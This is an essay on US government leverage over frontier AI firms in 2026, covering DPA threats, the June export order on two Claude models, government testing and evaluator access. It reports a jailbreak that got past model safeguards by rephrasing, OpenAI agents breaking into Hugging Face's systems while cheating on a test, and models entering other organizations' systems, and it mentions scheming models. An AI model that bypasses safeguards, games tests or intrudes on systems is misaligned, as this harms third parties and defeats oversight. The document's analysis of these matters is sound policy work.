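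Anthropic could also have argued that training a model is a form of speech, and that the government cannot force a company to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has treated some decisions by social media companies about what to show users as protected speech, but it has not decided whether training an AI model is protected too.

Baker argues that a DPA threat can work without a clear legal basis if the firm would rather not test the law in court. But the uncertainty gave Anthropic a reason to hold out. Rozenshtein expected it to obey a formal order under protest and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Willfully disobeying a DPA order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine equals about five seconds of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the prison term would presumably have worried its executives more.

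Hegseth never issued the order. By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the idea in favor of the supply chain designation. An order might have forced Anthropic to give up contract terms that the Pentagon had accepted, as Schneier on Security notes.

### Truman and the steel mills

The Supreme Court limited this kind of compulsion during the Korean War, for which Congress had written the DPA. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike over pay. President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

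Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution to take the mills and had it from neither. At the time, the DPA allowed the government to take some property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called the procedure "much too cumbersome." Congress let that part of the act expire the following year.

Courts now rely mostly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized his actions and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. If Congress has been silent, the extent of his power is less certain. Jackson thought Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had provided other ways of dealing with such disputes.

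A president who placed a priority order for Claude would be in the strongest legal position, because Congress has plainly authorized such orders. If he ordered Anthropic to retrain the model, the company would argue that Congress had never given him that power, and the government could not justify the order simply by saying that the country was at war. After the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, he returned them to their owners and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

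### An act that keeps expiring

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Those provisions lapsed in the fall of 2025, and agencies could not issue new rated contracts during the gap, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) reports that Congress later extended them to January 30, 2026, then to September 30.

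The next extension seems to have come in a temporary spending law that Trump signed in early September. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a section extending the DPA, and the neighboring extensions ran to December 11, when the law's funding also runs out, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reports that Trump invoked the act for oil on October 22, so it was evidently still in use then. In early December it therefore appears to be in force, but with only days left unless Congress extends it again. A separate bill would extend it by five years and change some of its terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

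The need for renewal gives Congress some control over how presidents use the act. The day after Hegseth's threat, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using it against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). If they were right, Hegseth's dispute with one software supplier put at risk a power that the Pentagon routinely uses for ordinary supplies.

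### The June order against two models

An export control requires a firm to hold a license before giving foreign persons a product, technology or software. The government does not have to buy anything or pay the firm for lost sales, and it can act quickly. The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a license for certain exports, without first publishing a proposal or waiting for comments.

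Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters usually concern particular customers and sometimes precede a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

In June 2026 the department used one against Anthropic's two newest and most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both models were good at finding weaknesses in software, which could help people repair it or break into it. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked much of this work for ordinary customers.

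Soon after Fable 5's release, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, reportedly found that they could get around the safeguards by rephrasing a question. They took their findings to the White House, according to media reports summarized in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Some reports suggest that they went to Anthropic first.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model) could have helped someone get a cyberweapon working. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He described the export control as a last resort.

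The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. The letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a license before any foreign person could have either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not explain the danger in detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

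In theory, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, but it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, certainly not in one evening. A company that sells to a hospital, for example, may not know whether the person typing is a Canadian doctor. Within hours, Anthropic had shut off both models for everyone, while its older models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter that exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5 but not Fable 5. The organizations that regained access operated or defended critical infrastructure, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 30 Commerce withdrew the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable 5 again after 18 days.

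### Whether an answer to a prompt is an export

The government has undisputed power to control exports, but people disagree about whether Anthropic is exporting anything when Claude answers a question from a user in Toronto.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by Rozenshtein, distinguishes between the model's weights, its answers and the user's access to it. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put some weights under export control in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. The user in Toronto never receives the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect foreign employees at Anthropic, perhaps including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

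Answers from Anthropic's models might count as exports if they contain controlled technology, such as instructions for operating a cyberweapon. But most answers don't, so to justify blocking them all, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the ones that do.

In its letter, Commerce went further and treated access itself as something it could license. Under export rules, "releasing" technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model is a release, because the user sees neither its weights nor its source code. In 2016 Commerce itself said that merely having potential access to technology is not a release.

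The government could point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a rival model. A user might extract much of what makes the model valuable this way without seeing the weights. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares distillation to recovering a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs. Recovering source code is also possible with effort, yet the export rules do not treat giving the runnable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

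Past practice also favors Anthropic. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

The letter's stated legal grounds were narrower than its effect. One was a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the order also covered people such as a nurse in Norway. The other allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better but does not settle whether access to the models counts as an export. Mayer Brown accepts, however, that the models' reported abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence.

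On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, so it probably avoided a ruling on whether it could issue a similar one again.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. As the company described it, a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

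The company distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Testers inside and outside the government had spent thousands of hours looking for one in Fable 5 without finding one. Anthropic thought every developer's safeguards had narrow weaknesses, so a rule against selling any model with such a weakness would stop nearly all new releases.

Many security specialists agreed, and dozens of executives signed a letter organized by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, which described the ability as normal in a model built to write secure code. Chris Wysopal, a cofounder of the software security company Veracode, signed it and argued that a ban would hurt defenders as well as attackers. He said the usual response to such a flaw is to tell the company and let it fix the flaw. A researcher who had reviewed the findings said the testers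 were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI," according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

This criticism is substantial, but the signatories may not have seen everything the government had. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis acknowledges that officials may have had a legitimate security concern, even if their response was disproportionate. If Sacks was right about what the jailbreak could do, it was defensible to shut the model down before arguing about it.

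Officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities, which made their case harder to believe. Hegseth celebrated the order by posting that "every passing day" proved him right to have thrown Anthropic out of the Pentagon. His post gave people a reason to suspect that the contract dispute had influenced Commerce's decision, though it does not show why Commerce acted.

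### A request refused and an order obeyed

If Sacks's account is correct, Anthropic refused when officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5, but complied within hours when they ordered it to. The reported danger was the same both times, and the main difference was that refusing the order would break the law.

A willful violation of export controls can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison. Even without a criminal case, the government can impose a civil penalty of more than $300,000 for each violation. If it counted every foreign user as a violation, serving 1,000 of them could cost Anthropic over $300 million. Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

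Obeying the order was expensive too. Anthropic's reported figures imply that its revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If it lost an eighth of that for 18 days, the order cost it roughly $200 million, as much as the Pentagon could have paid it over two years. We do not know the actual loss, and many customers could switch to older Claude models, but the company evidently accepted the risk of a large loss.

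In the contract dispute, by contrast, officials negotiated for weeks, threatened Anthropic and then excluded it, but the company did not change its two limits. The comparison makes legal penalties look far more effective than purchases, but the demands also differed. In the contract dispute, officials wanted Anthropic to permit uses it considered wrong. In June they wanted it to stop selling something, and Amodei had recently written that the government should have the power to block dangerous models. Anthropic objected to the evidence and the procedure, so it could obey without giving up a principle.

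It is unclear what the government got in return for lifting the order. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records the withdrawal but no conditions. Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington, and they may have agreed on changes to the safeguards. Officials may also have decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought, or that the order was doing too much harm.

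The government may have gained more from another company. On June 26 a rival developer said it had shown officials its next models before release and would offer them first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It did this at the government's request and called it a "short-term step." An executive order of June 2 had already set up this kind of voluntary cooperation, so the rival might have agreed anyway. But the government had just taken a competitor's best products off the market, which must have made the request harder to refuse.

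The order also created problems for the government. According to CEPA, it hurt the people who defend computer systems and angered Europeans. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls encourage foreign buyers to switch to other suppliers, even inferior ones. Rozenshtein expected both sides to want a quick settlement, since a long ban could damage confidence in the whole American AI industry. These problems would have made it much harder for officials to keep the models off for a year than to get them switched off in an evening.

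### Owning shares and opening investigations

The government can also buy part of a company. In August 2025 it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had awarded the company but not yet paid. Intel said the government would have no seat on its board and no special right to information. The government also agreed to vote its shares as the board recommended, with limited exceptions.

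The government therefore gained a financial interest in Intel but little formal control. Its leverage probably came more from the money it had not yet paid Intel, and from Trump, who had publicly demanded the chief executive's resignation two weeks earlier. The same approach would be difficult with Anthropic, which is worth nearly $2 trillion. A tenth of the company would cost about $200 billion, and the founders would still hold a majority of the votes on most matters.

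Investigations take far fewer resources. On September 30, 2026, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI firms. The FTC can demand documents and written answers from a company that has no government contracts. In January 2024 it ordered Anthropic, OpenAI and three of their large partners to explain their investments and partnerships, without accusing any of them of breaking the law.

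The FTC cannot order a firm to build a safer model without evidence of something illegal, such as a false claim about security. A firm that settles such a case may have to run a security program for years and let outside assessors check it. In a few cases, the FTC has made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data.

### What each power can achieve

The ratings below are rough judgments of how much leverage each power could give the government over a frontier AI firm. They are based on the assumption that courts would allow the more established uses of these powers.

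| Power | Supply on its own terms | Information | Security against theft | Development and pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA priority orders | Strong for existing products | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| DPA forced contracts and allocation | Uncertain if the terms or product must change | Weak | Weak | Possibly strong, but untested |
| DPA reporting | None | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Export control | None | Moderate | Moderate | Strong for release, weak for development |
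| Minority share purchase | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| FTC investigation | None | Strong on the matter under investigation | Moderate | Weak |

Export controls get only a moderate rating for security because they restrict whom a firm may lawfully give its weights to, which does not stop theft. Officials can use the DPA's reporting power to learn that a firm's protections are poor, but they would need another power to make the firm improve them. Export controls can also give officials some information, because a firm that wants a license may have to explain its model to them.

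The allocation power could affect the pace of AI development more than the other powers. An AI firm needs large numbers of chips, and a president might try to ration them as Truman's government rationed aluminum. A firm with half as many chips would probably train its next model more slowly. No president has tried to ration chips this way, and the firms would certainly sue.

The June order delayed the sale of finished products and had much less effect on development. Barring foreign researchers from the two models must have disrupted Anthropic's work for a while, but the order did not forbid the company from training a successor.

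### Stopping a firm and making it work well

The events of 2026 mostly support the common claim that a state can stop a firm more easily than it can make the firm do good work. Anyone with an account could check whether Fable 5 was off by sending it a question. If Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude, he would have needed the company's own engineers, and might not have discovered for months whether they had done it badly. Truman had the same difficulty with the steel mills. After taking them over, Sawyer asked the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government.

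The claim is less convincing for ordinary goods. An Army inspector can switch on a generator and see whether it works, so a priority order for generators gets the Army what it wants. Steel is also fairly easy to test. Compulsion is difficult when the government wants something new whose quality it cannot easily check.

Stopping a firm can be difficult too. Anthropic could withdraw its models because it controlled access to the computers they ran on. But some developers publish their models' weights, and the Pentagon itself has deployed dozens of such models, according to Schneier on Security. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, a letter to the developer cannot recall those copies.

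The government can also use a ban to get a firm to do work. Suppose a firm earns $10 million a day from a model, and officials will not let it sell the model until it repairs a flaw. Its best engineers could make the repair in 10 days, while a less experienced team would need 30. Assigning its best engineers spares the firm $200 million in lost earnings, so officials don't have to monitor its effort.

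The firm will do what it must to pass the government's test, and perhaps nothing more. If the test is poor, the firm may block the one trick officials know about and leave similar ones open. Martijn Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the United States has no trusted, standard process for judging the security risks of frontier models. In June, Anthropic had a strong incentive to satisfy the government, but it could not tell from the letter what it had to fix.

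## Does losing the sole-buyer position mean losing oversight?

The export order of June 2026 took two of Anthropic's models off the market, but it gave officials little idea of what the company was training next. A common argument holds that the American state lost its view of such work when it stopped being the main customer:

1. The state oversaw strategic technology through its position as a buyer.
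2. It is not a major buyer of frontier AI.
3. No other power gives it a comparable view of how firms develop the technology.
4. It therefore lacks oversight of frontier AI's risks.

Oversight here means learning about a danger early enough to act, and having the power to act.

### Buying half of what a firm sells

Suppose an AI firm answers 200 billion requests a year, and the US government buys half of those answers as a finished service on the firm's usual terms. Officials would get to know the current model very well. Thousands of civil servants would notice when it invented a legal citation or stopped working for an afternoon, and their complaints might be better evidence of its reliability than most published tests.

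Officials would learn almost nothing about training from the purchase itself. They would not know when the firm began work on the next model, what data it used, whether an unfinished version had tried to deceive its testers, or whether the safety staff had asked for a delay. Buying the other half of the output would not help, because they would only see more answers from the same finished model.

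Suppose the government buys no answers but pays $2 billion toward a $10 billion training project. In return, officials attend monthly reviews and see the test results before each payment. They would follow the model's development closely without using it. The Air Force got its early view of the SAGE computer in much the same way.

A defender of the argument could reply that a customer that accounts for half of a firm's sales can demand to see the training. Emerson's theory of dependence allows for this, and the firm would probably agree rather than lose half its business. But officials would have to make the demand and know what to ask for. The F-35's buyers had at least as much bargaining power and still failed to get the data they needed for repairs.

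A better reply is that the government, as the sole buyer of weapons, usually had to pay for developing them too. The historical claim then becomes that the state could see inside the development it paid for, which is narrower and easier to defend. The matching claim about AI is that the state pays for little of frontier AI's development, which is also true. The argument still holds in this form, but it implies that we should not expect more government subscriptions to restore that visibility.

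Even the narrower claim overstates past oversight. Officials in the weapons plants mostly checked price, performance and secrecy, and had less reason to look for harm to outsiders. Any buyer would worry about an AI model that ignores instructions or leaks secrets, because those are defects in the product, but a model that helps a stranger make a biological weapon could still meet the Pentagon's needs.

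The claim that the state is a minor customer is harder to dispute. Governments provide less than 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue. That figure may leave out some use through contractors such as Palantir, but indirect customers usually have less access to the AI firm than direct ones. The government could also bargain with things it controls that AI firms need, such as permits for power plants, but that would be a different kind of leverage from buying.

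### Inspectors who are not customers

Other powers can sometimes give the state a view of a company comparable to the one it has as sole buyer. Federal examiners work full time inside the largest American banks, although the government is not the banks' main customer. A drug company has to show the Food and Drug Administration its plans before it tests a new drug on people, and its results before it can sell the drug. This access comes from laws that apply whoever buys the product.

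The United States has something similar for AI in one respect, because the Defense Production Act lets the president demand reports on training. The government has chosen not to use this power for that purpose since January 2025. Officials now get their information mainly through newer arrangements, most of which are voluntary.

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, building on earlier partnerships that it had renegotiated. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

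Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. A model that refuses to write malicious software may still be able to write it, since a refusal shows only that the safeguard worked that time. Testers can use the unprotected version to learn what a criminal could do after getting around the safeguards. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems, where officials can presumably ask questions that would reveal secrets if entered into the public version.

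CAISI therefore learns more about a model's dangerous abilities than an ordinary customer could, even one that bought half the output. But it mostly sees what the model can do, and less of how the firm trained it or uses it internally. NIST describes the agreements as encouraging "voluntary product improvements," so a firm can ignore the advice. A firm might hesitate to ignore it because the department that runs CAISI also issued the June export order, but for the same reason it could be more careful about what it shows the testers.

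An executive order of June 2 set up a similar voluntary process that lets the government examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before their release (Newsday, 2026). An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). If a firm spends six months training a model and two months preparing it for release, a 90-day review would start before training ends. A one-month review would start when the firm is almost ready to sell and delay costs it most.

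Outsiders have had trouble judging the process. In a September 9 letter, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged President Trump to publish the framework for these reviews. The coalition objected to a confidential process that gave the government priority access.

### Evaluators inside the firms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. In October Anthropic began giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

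Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risk, though it can remove narrowly defined details. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing the details.

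This goes further than METR's earlier work. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating firms shared with METR their most capable internal models and the models' raw "chains of thought," the text a model produces while working through a problem. They also told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote each firm a private report, and the firms then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

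The new arrangement, in which METR works inside Anthropic at the company's invitation, resembles Lincoln's engineers living near IBM's plant. But Lincoln was working for the Air Force, which could change IBM's orders, while METR reports to the public. Officials can read what METR publishes, but they cannot tell it what to investigate.

Other evaluators get less access. Reuters describes three levels at Anthropic, with METR at the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, started at that level by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

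OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether the company's models might secretly work against its intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR is to study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Both assignments cover models during training, which an ordinary customer never sees.

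The publication terms are stricter in places. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

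Money and staff relations could also limit what evaluators find. Anthropic pays Accenture, one of its evaluators, and the two companies run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the firms they assess. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for METR to stop working with a firm that restricts it too much.

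OpenAI dismissed three employees in the fall, and two of them said they believed it was because of their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, evaluators will learn less if employees are afraid to talk to them.

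An evaluator has little power beyond publicity. If Anthropic ended METR's access, METR could announce it, and customers or investors might react. The Federal Trade Commission might have a case if a firm lied about its evaluators. But no law requires Anthropic to restore METR's access.

### A promise at the White House and a law in Illinois

On September 29, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The firms agreed to monitor their models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the monitoring worked, and to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator. A committee of each firm's board is supposed to receive the reports and make sure the firm fixes the problems the auditors find.

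The reports go to the firm's own directors. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It also doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One firm could keep its promise by letting its auditor watch a training run, and another by offering a questionnaire. Trump called the accord morally binding, but officials will learn from it only what the firms choose to tell them.

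IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the signatories as allowing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws." Illinois has already done something similar with SB 315, a state law on audits of AI developers. An audit law can penalize a firm for shutting out its auditor, which would only break a promise under the accord.

Illinois can apply its law to companies based in California because they do business in Illinois, whether or not its agencies are large customers. But a single state has limited bargaining power, and Congress could override its law. The scope of an audit also limits what it reveals. An auditor who checks only whether a firm followed its own safety plan may not report that the plan itself is bad.

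### A regulator without a purchase order

The European Union (EU) is neither the main customer of the American AI firms nor their home government, but it can set conditions on access to its market. Its AI Act of 2024 requires firms that offer a general-purpose model in the EU to document how they trained and tested it.

Firms that develop the most powerful models have further duties. The act presumes that a model could cause large-scale harm if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's order. The firm must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will, which it can often know before training ends. It must also test the model, reduce the dangers it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

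Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model for itself and, if necessary, order a firm to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a firm up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Three percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, at its sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, would be about $2 billion, ten times the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement.

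A firm can escape most of this oversight by leaving Europe. Suppose it earns 100 in annual profit, 15 of it in Europe. If the rules cost it 2 a year, it will stay and comply, even if European governments buy nothing from it. If they cost it 20, it will leave unless it expects the European market to grow. The Commission's leverage is therefore limited by how much all Europeans buy from the firm, which is far more than any agency could buy.

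European oversight also has gaps. The duties mainly cover models that a firm puts on the European market, so they may largely not apply to models it keeps for its own research. The US government has threatened tariffs over European rules for American technology companies, which could make the Commission reluctant to use its strongest powers. The Commission also does not automatically pass the information it receives to the US government.

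| Arrangement | What it can show | Who sees it | If a firm refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | A model's abilities, often without safeguards and before release | Federal officials | No direct penalty |
| Embedded evaluators | Training records, internal use and safety practices, within agreed limits | Evaluators, then the public in part | Bad publicity |
| White House accord | Whether internal controls work | The firm's board and its chosen auditor | A broken promise |
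| Illinois's SB 315 | Whatever falls within the audit | Auditors, and others as the law provides | Possible penalties under state law |
| EU AI Act | Training and test documents, incidents and sometimes the model itself | The European Commission | Fines or loss of the European market |

Nobody in the table has both METR's closeness to Anthropic's work and the Commission's power to punish a refusal, and the US government currently has neither. It is therefore roughly true that, in late 2026, no power Washington is using lets it see AI development as well as the Air Force saw SAGE. But this isn't an unavoidable result of being a small customer, because Congress could give American officials rights like the Commission's even if the government bought no subscriptions.

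### Why law may replace money

There is some historical reason to expect the state to move in that direction. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, studied how the American state, firms and researchers shared control of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. She argues that technologies like these, with great economic value and military importance, follow a fairly predictable political course.

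At first, the government pays for much of the research because private investors cannot tell whether it will lead to anything they can sell. Once products appear, private investors take over the funding, and firms become better than the government at developing them. Later, a few firms dominate the market and come into conflict with the government, often after an accident or misuse frightens the public.

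In Leung's model, the state's research money and technical ability matter less as the technology matures, but its power to make rules matters more. Legislators find it easier to regulate a technology once it has specific products and companies. The government's shrinking share of purchases is therefore an incomplete measure of its leverage, since regulation may replace the influence it loses as a buyer.

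Her predictions have been fairly accurate. In 2019 she rejected the common view that AI firms were becoming too powerful to regulate, and expected the state to restrict them with tools such as export controls. The June 2026 order closely matches that prediction. She also expected the industry to divide between firms that refused on ethical grounds to work with the state and firms that willingly sold to it. Anthropic fits neither group well, because it refused two military uses while supporting most others.

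Her expectation that researchers would lose influence has also held up less well. Employees' anger helped push OpenAI to rewrite its Pentagon contract in March 2026. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered other organizations' systems. The federal government's main public response to these accidents was a voluntary accord rather than immediate regulation.

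Aerospace may also be a poor guide to AI. Leung doubts that the American aerospace industry could have supported itself without the government as an early investor and a large customer. Frontier AI firms have other customers and investors, so the state's spending gives it less leverage over them while it waits for new laws. Her model is mostly about who controls a technology and who can get hold of it, but a government can become good at keeping an AI system away from foreigners without knowing the system's faults.

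### Buying back in

Some people would answer the argument by making the state a dominant customer or funder again. The best-known case for this is *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He expects AI systems far more capable than people within a few years and thinks no start-up should be in charge of them. He argues that only a government can protect the model weights from Chinese spies and provide a proper chain of command, and that a secure lead over China would allow time to make the systems safe.

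Aschenbrenner does not think the government has to nationalize the firms. He suggests the arrangement could look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Later in 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, with long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies.

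These proposals would work better than buying more of the finished service. To account for half of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, the government would have to spend about $34 billion a year, nearly half of Lockheed Martin's total sales in 2024. That would give it great leverage over one firm, but officials could not observe training until the government used that leverage to get access. A jointly funded project could include them from the start.

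The main objection to such a project is that the state would be overseeing the work while also being a customer that wants it finished quickly. An official who wanted to stop a dangerous training run would have to persuade superiors whose goal was to finish before China. If they ignored him, secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to find out. Supporters reply that private firms are also racing, with weaker security and no duty to the public. That is a fair criticism of the firms, but it is not a reason to expect officials under military pressure to be more patient.

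### Making the duty general

Others want legislation to do what contracts once did. In their Schneier on Security essay about the Anthropic dispute, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier accept that the Pentagon will try to fight as effectively as it can and that companies will try to please their customers. They therefore think citizens who object to AI surveillance or autonomous weapons should ask for laws against those uses and stronger legal protection for companies in government purchasing.

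General laws can also cover development. They can bind a firm that sells nothing to the government, and a firm cannot escape them by giving up a contract. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, refers to catastrophic risks and defines a company's affiliates to include businesses linked through an intermediary. Such a definition could stop a developer from avoiding its duties by moving a model to a sister company.

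The most serious difficulty is expertise. A law can make a firm hand over its training records, but officials may lack the knowledge to understand them. The Air Force had this problem with SAGE even though it was paying for everything, and had to hire Lincoln to judge the design. The people who best understand frontier models often work for the firms, which can pay them much more than a regulator could. If a law takes two years to pass, the firms may also have stopped using the methods it requires them to report on.

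Bank supervision suggests a partial answer. National banks pay fees that fund their federal examiners, so the regulator does not rely on Congress for its annual budget, but a bank cannot use its fee to choose a friendlier examiner. A law imposing similar fees on AI developers could pay for people like METR's staff and give them legal rights of access. Examiners could still come to see matters as the firms do, particularly if they hope to work for one later.

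### Leaving the firms their independence

Some people think the state's weakness as a buyer is partly an advantage, because they worry about what officials might do with powerful AI if nobody outside the government could refuse them. CEPA gives the example of a National Security Agency linguist who understands all 22 Arabic dialects. She would be so rare that the agency would have to save her time for the most important targets. An AI model could translate everyone's conversations at once, so a shortage of linguists would no longer limit surveillance.

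A company's ability to refuse to assist provides another limit. Anthropic sees its own restrictions this way, arguing that firms can and should put safety limits on their products. CEPA contrasts this with China, where the law requires companies to support the state's aims. American officials may find a reluctant supplier inconvenient, but supporters of company independence think a free country should accept some of that inconvenience.

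Critics object that companies are an unreliable and unelected check. OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Sanders and Schneier also point out that Anthropic had sought military business for years, and that a reputation for principle has commercial value when rival models are almost equally good. They report that users prefer the best firms' models to lower-ranked ones only about six times out of ten. A firm that gains customers by refusing the Pentagon this year could later find it more profitable to cooperate.

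Independence also doesn't protect against dangers that come from the firm itself. A company that can turn away every official can turn away those who would have noticed that its next model was unsafe. Supporters of independence could accept legal inspection of development and still defend a firm's right to decline military work. The two are compatible in principle, since an inspector can examine a model without having the right to use it in a war. The Pentagon would still object to letting firms decline military work, for the reasons it gave Anthropic in February.
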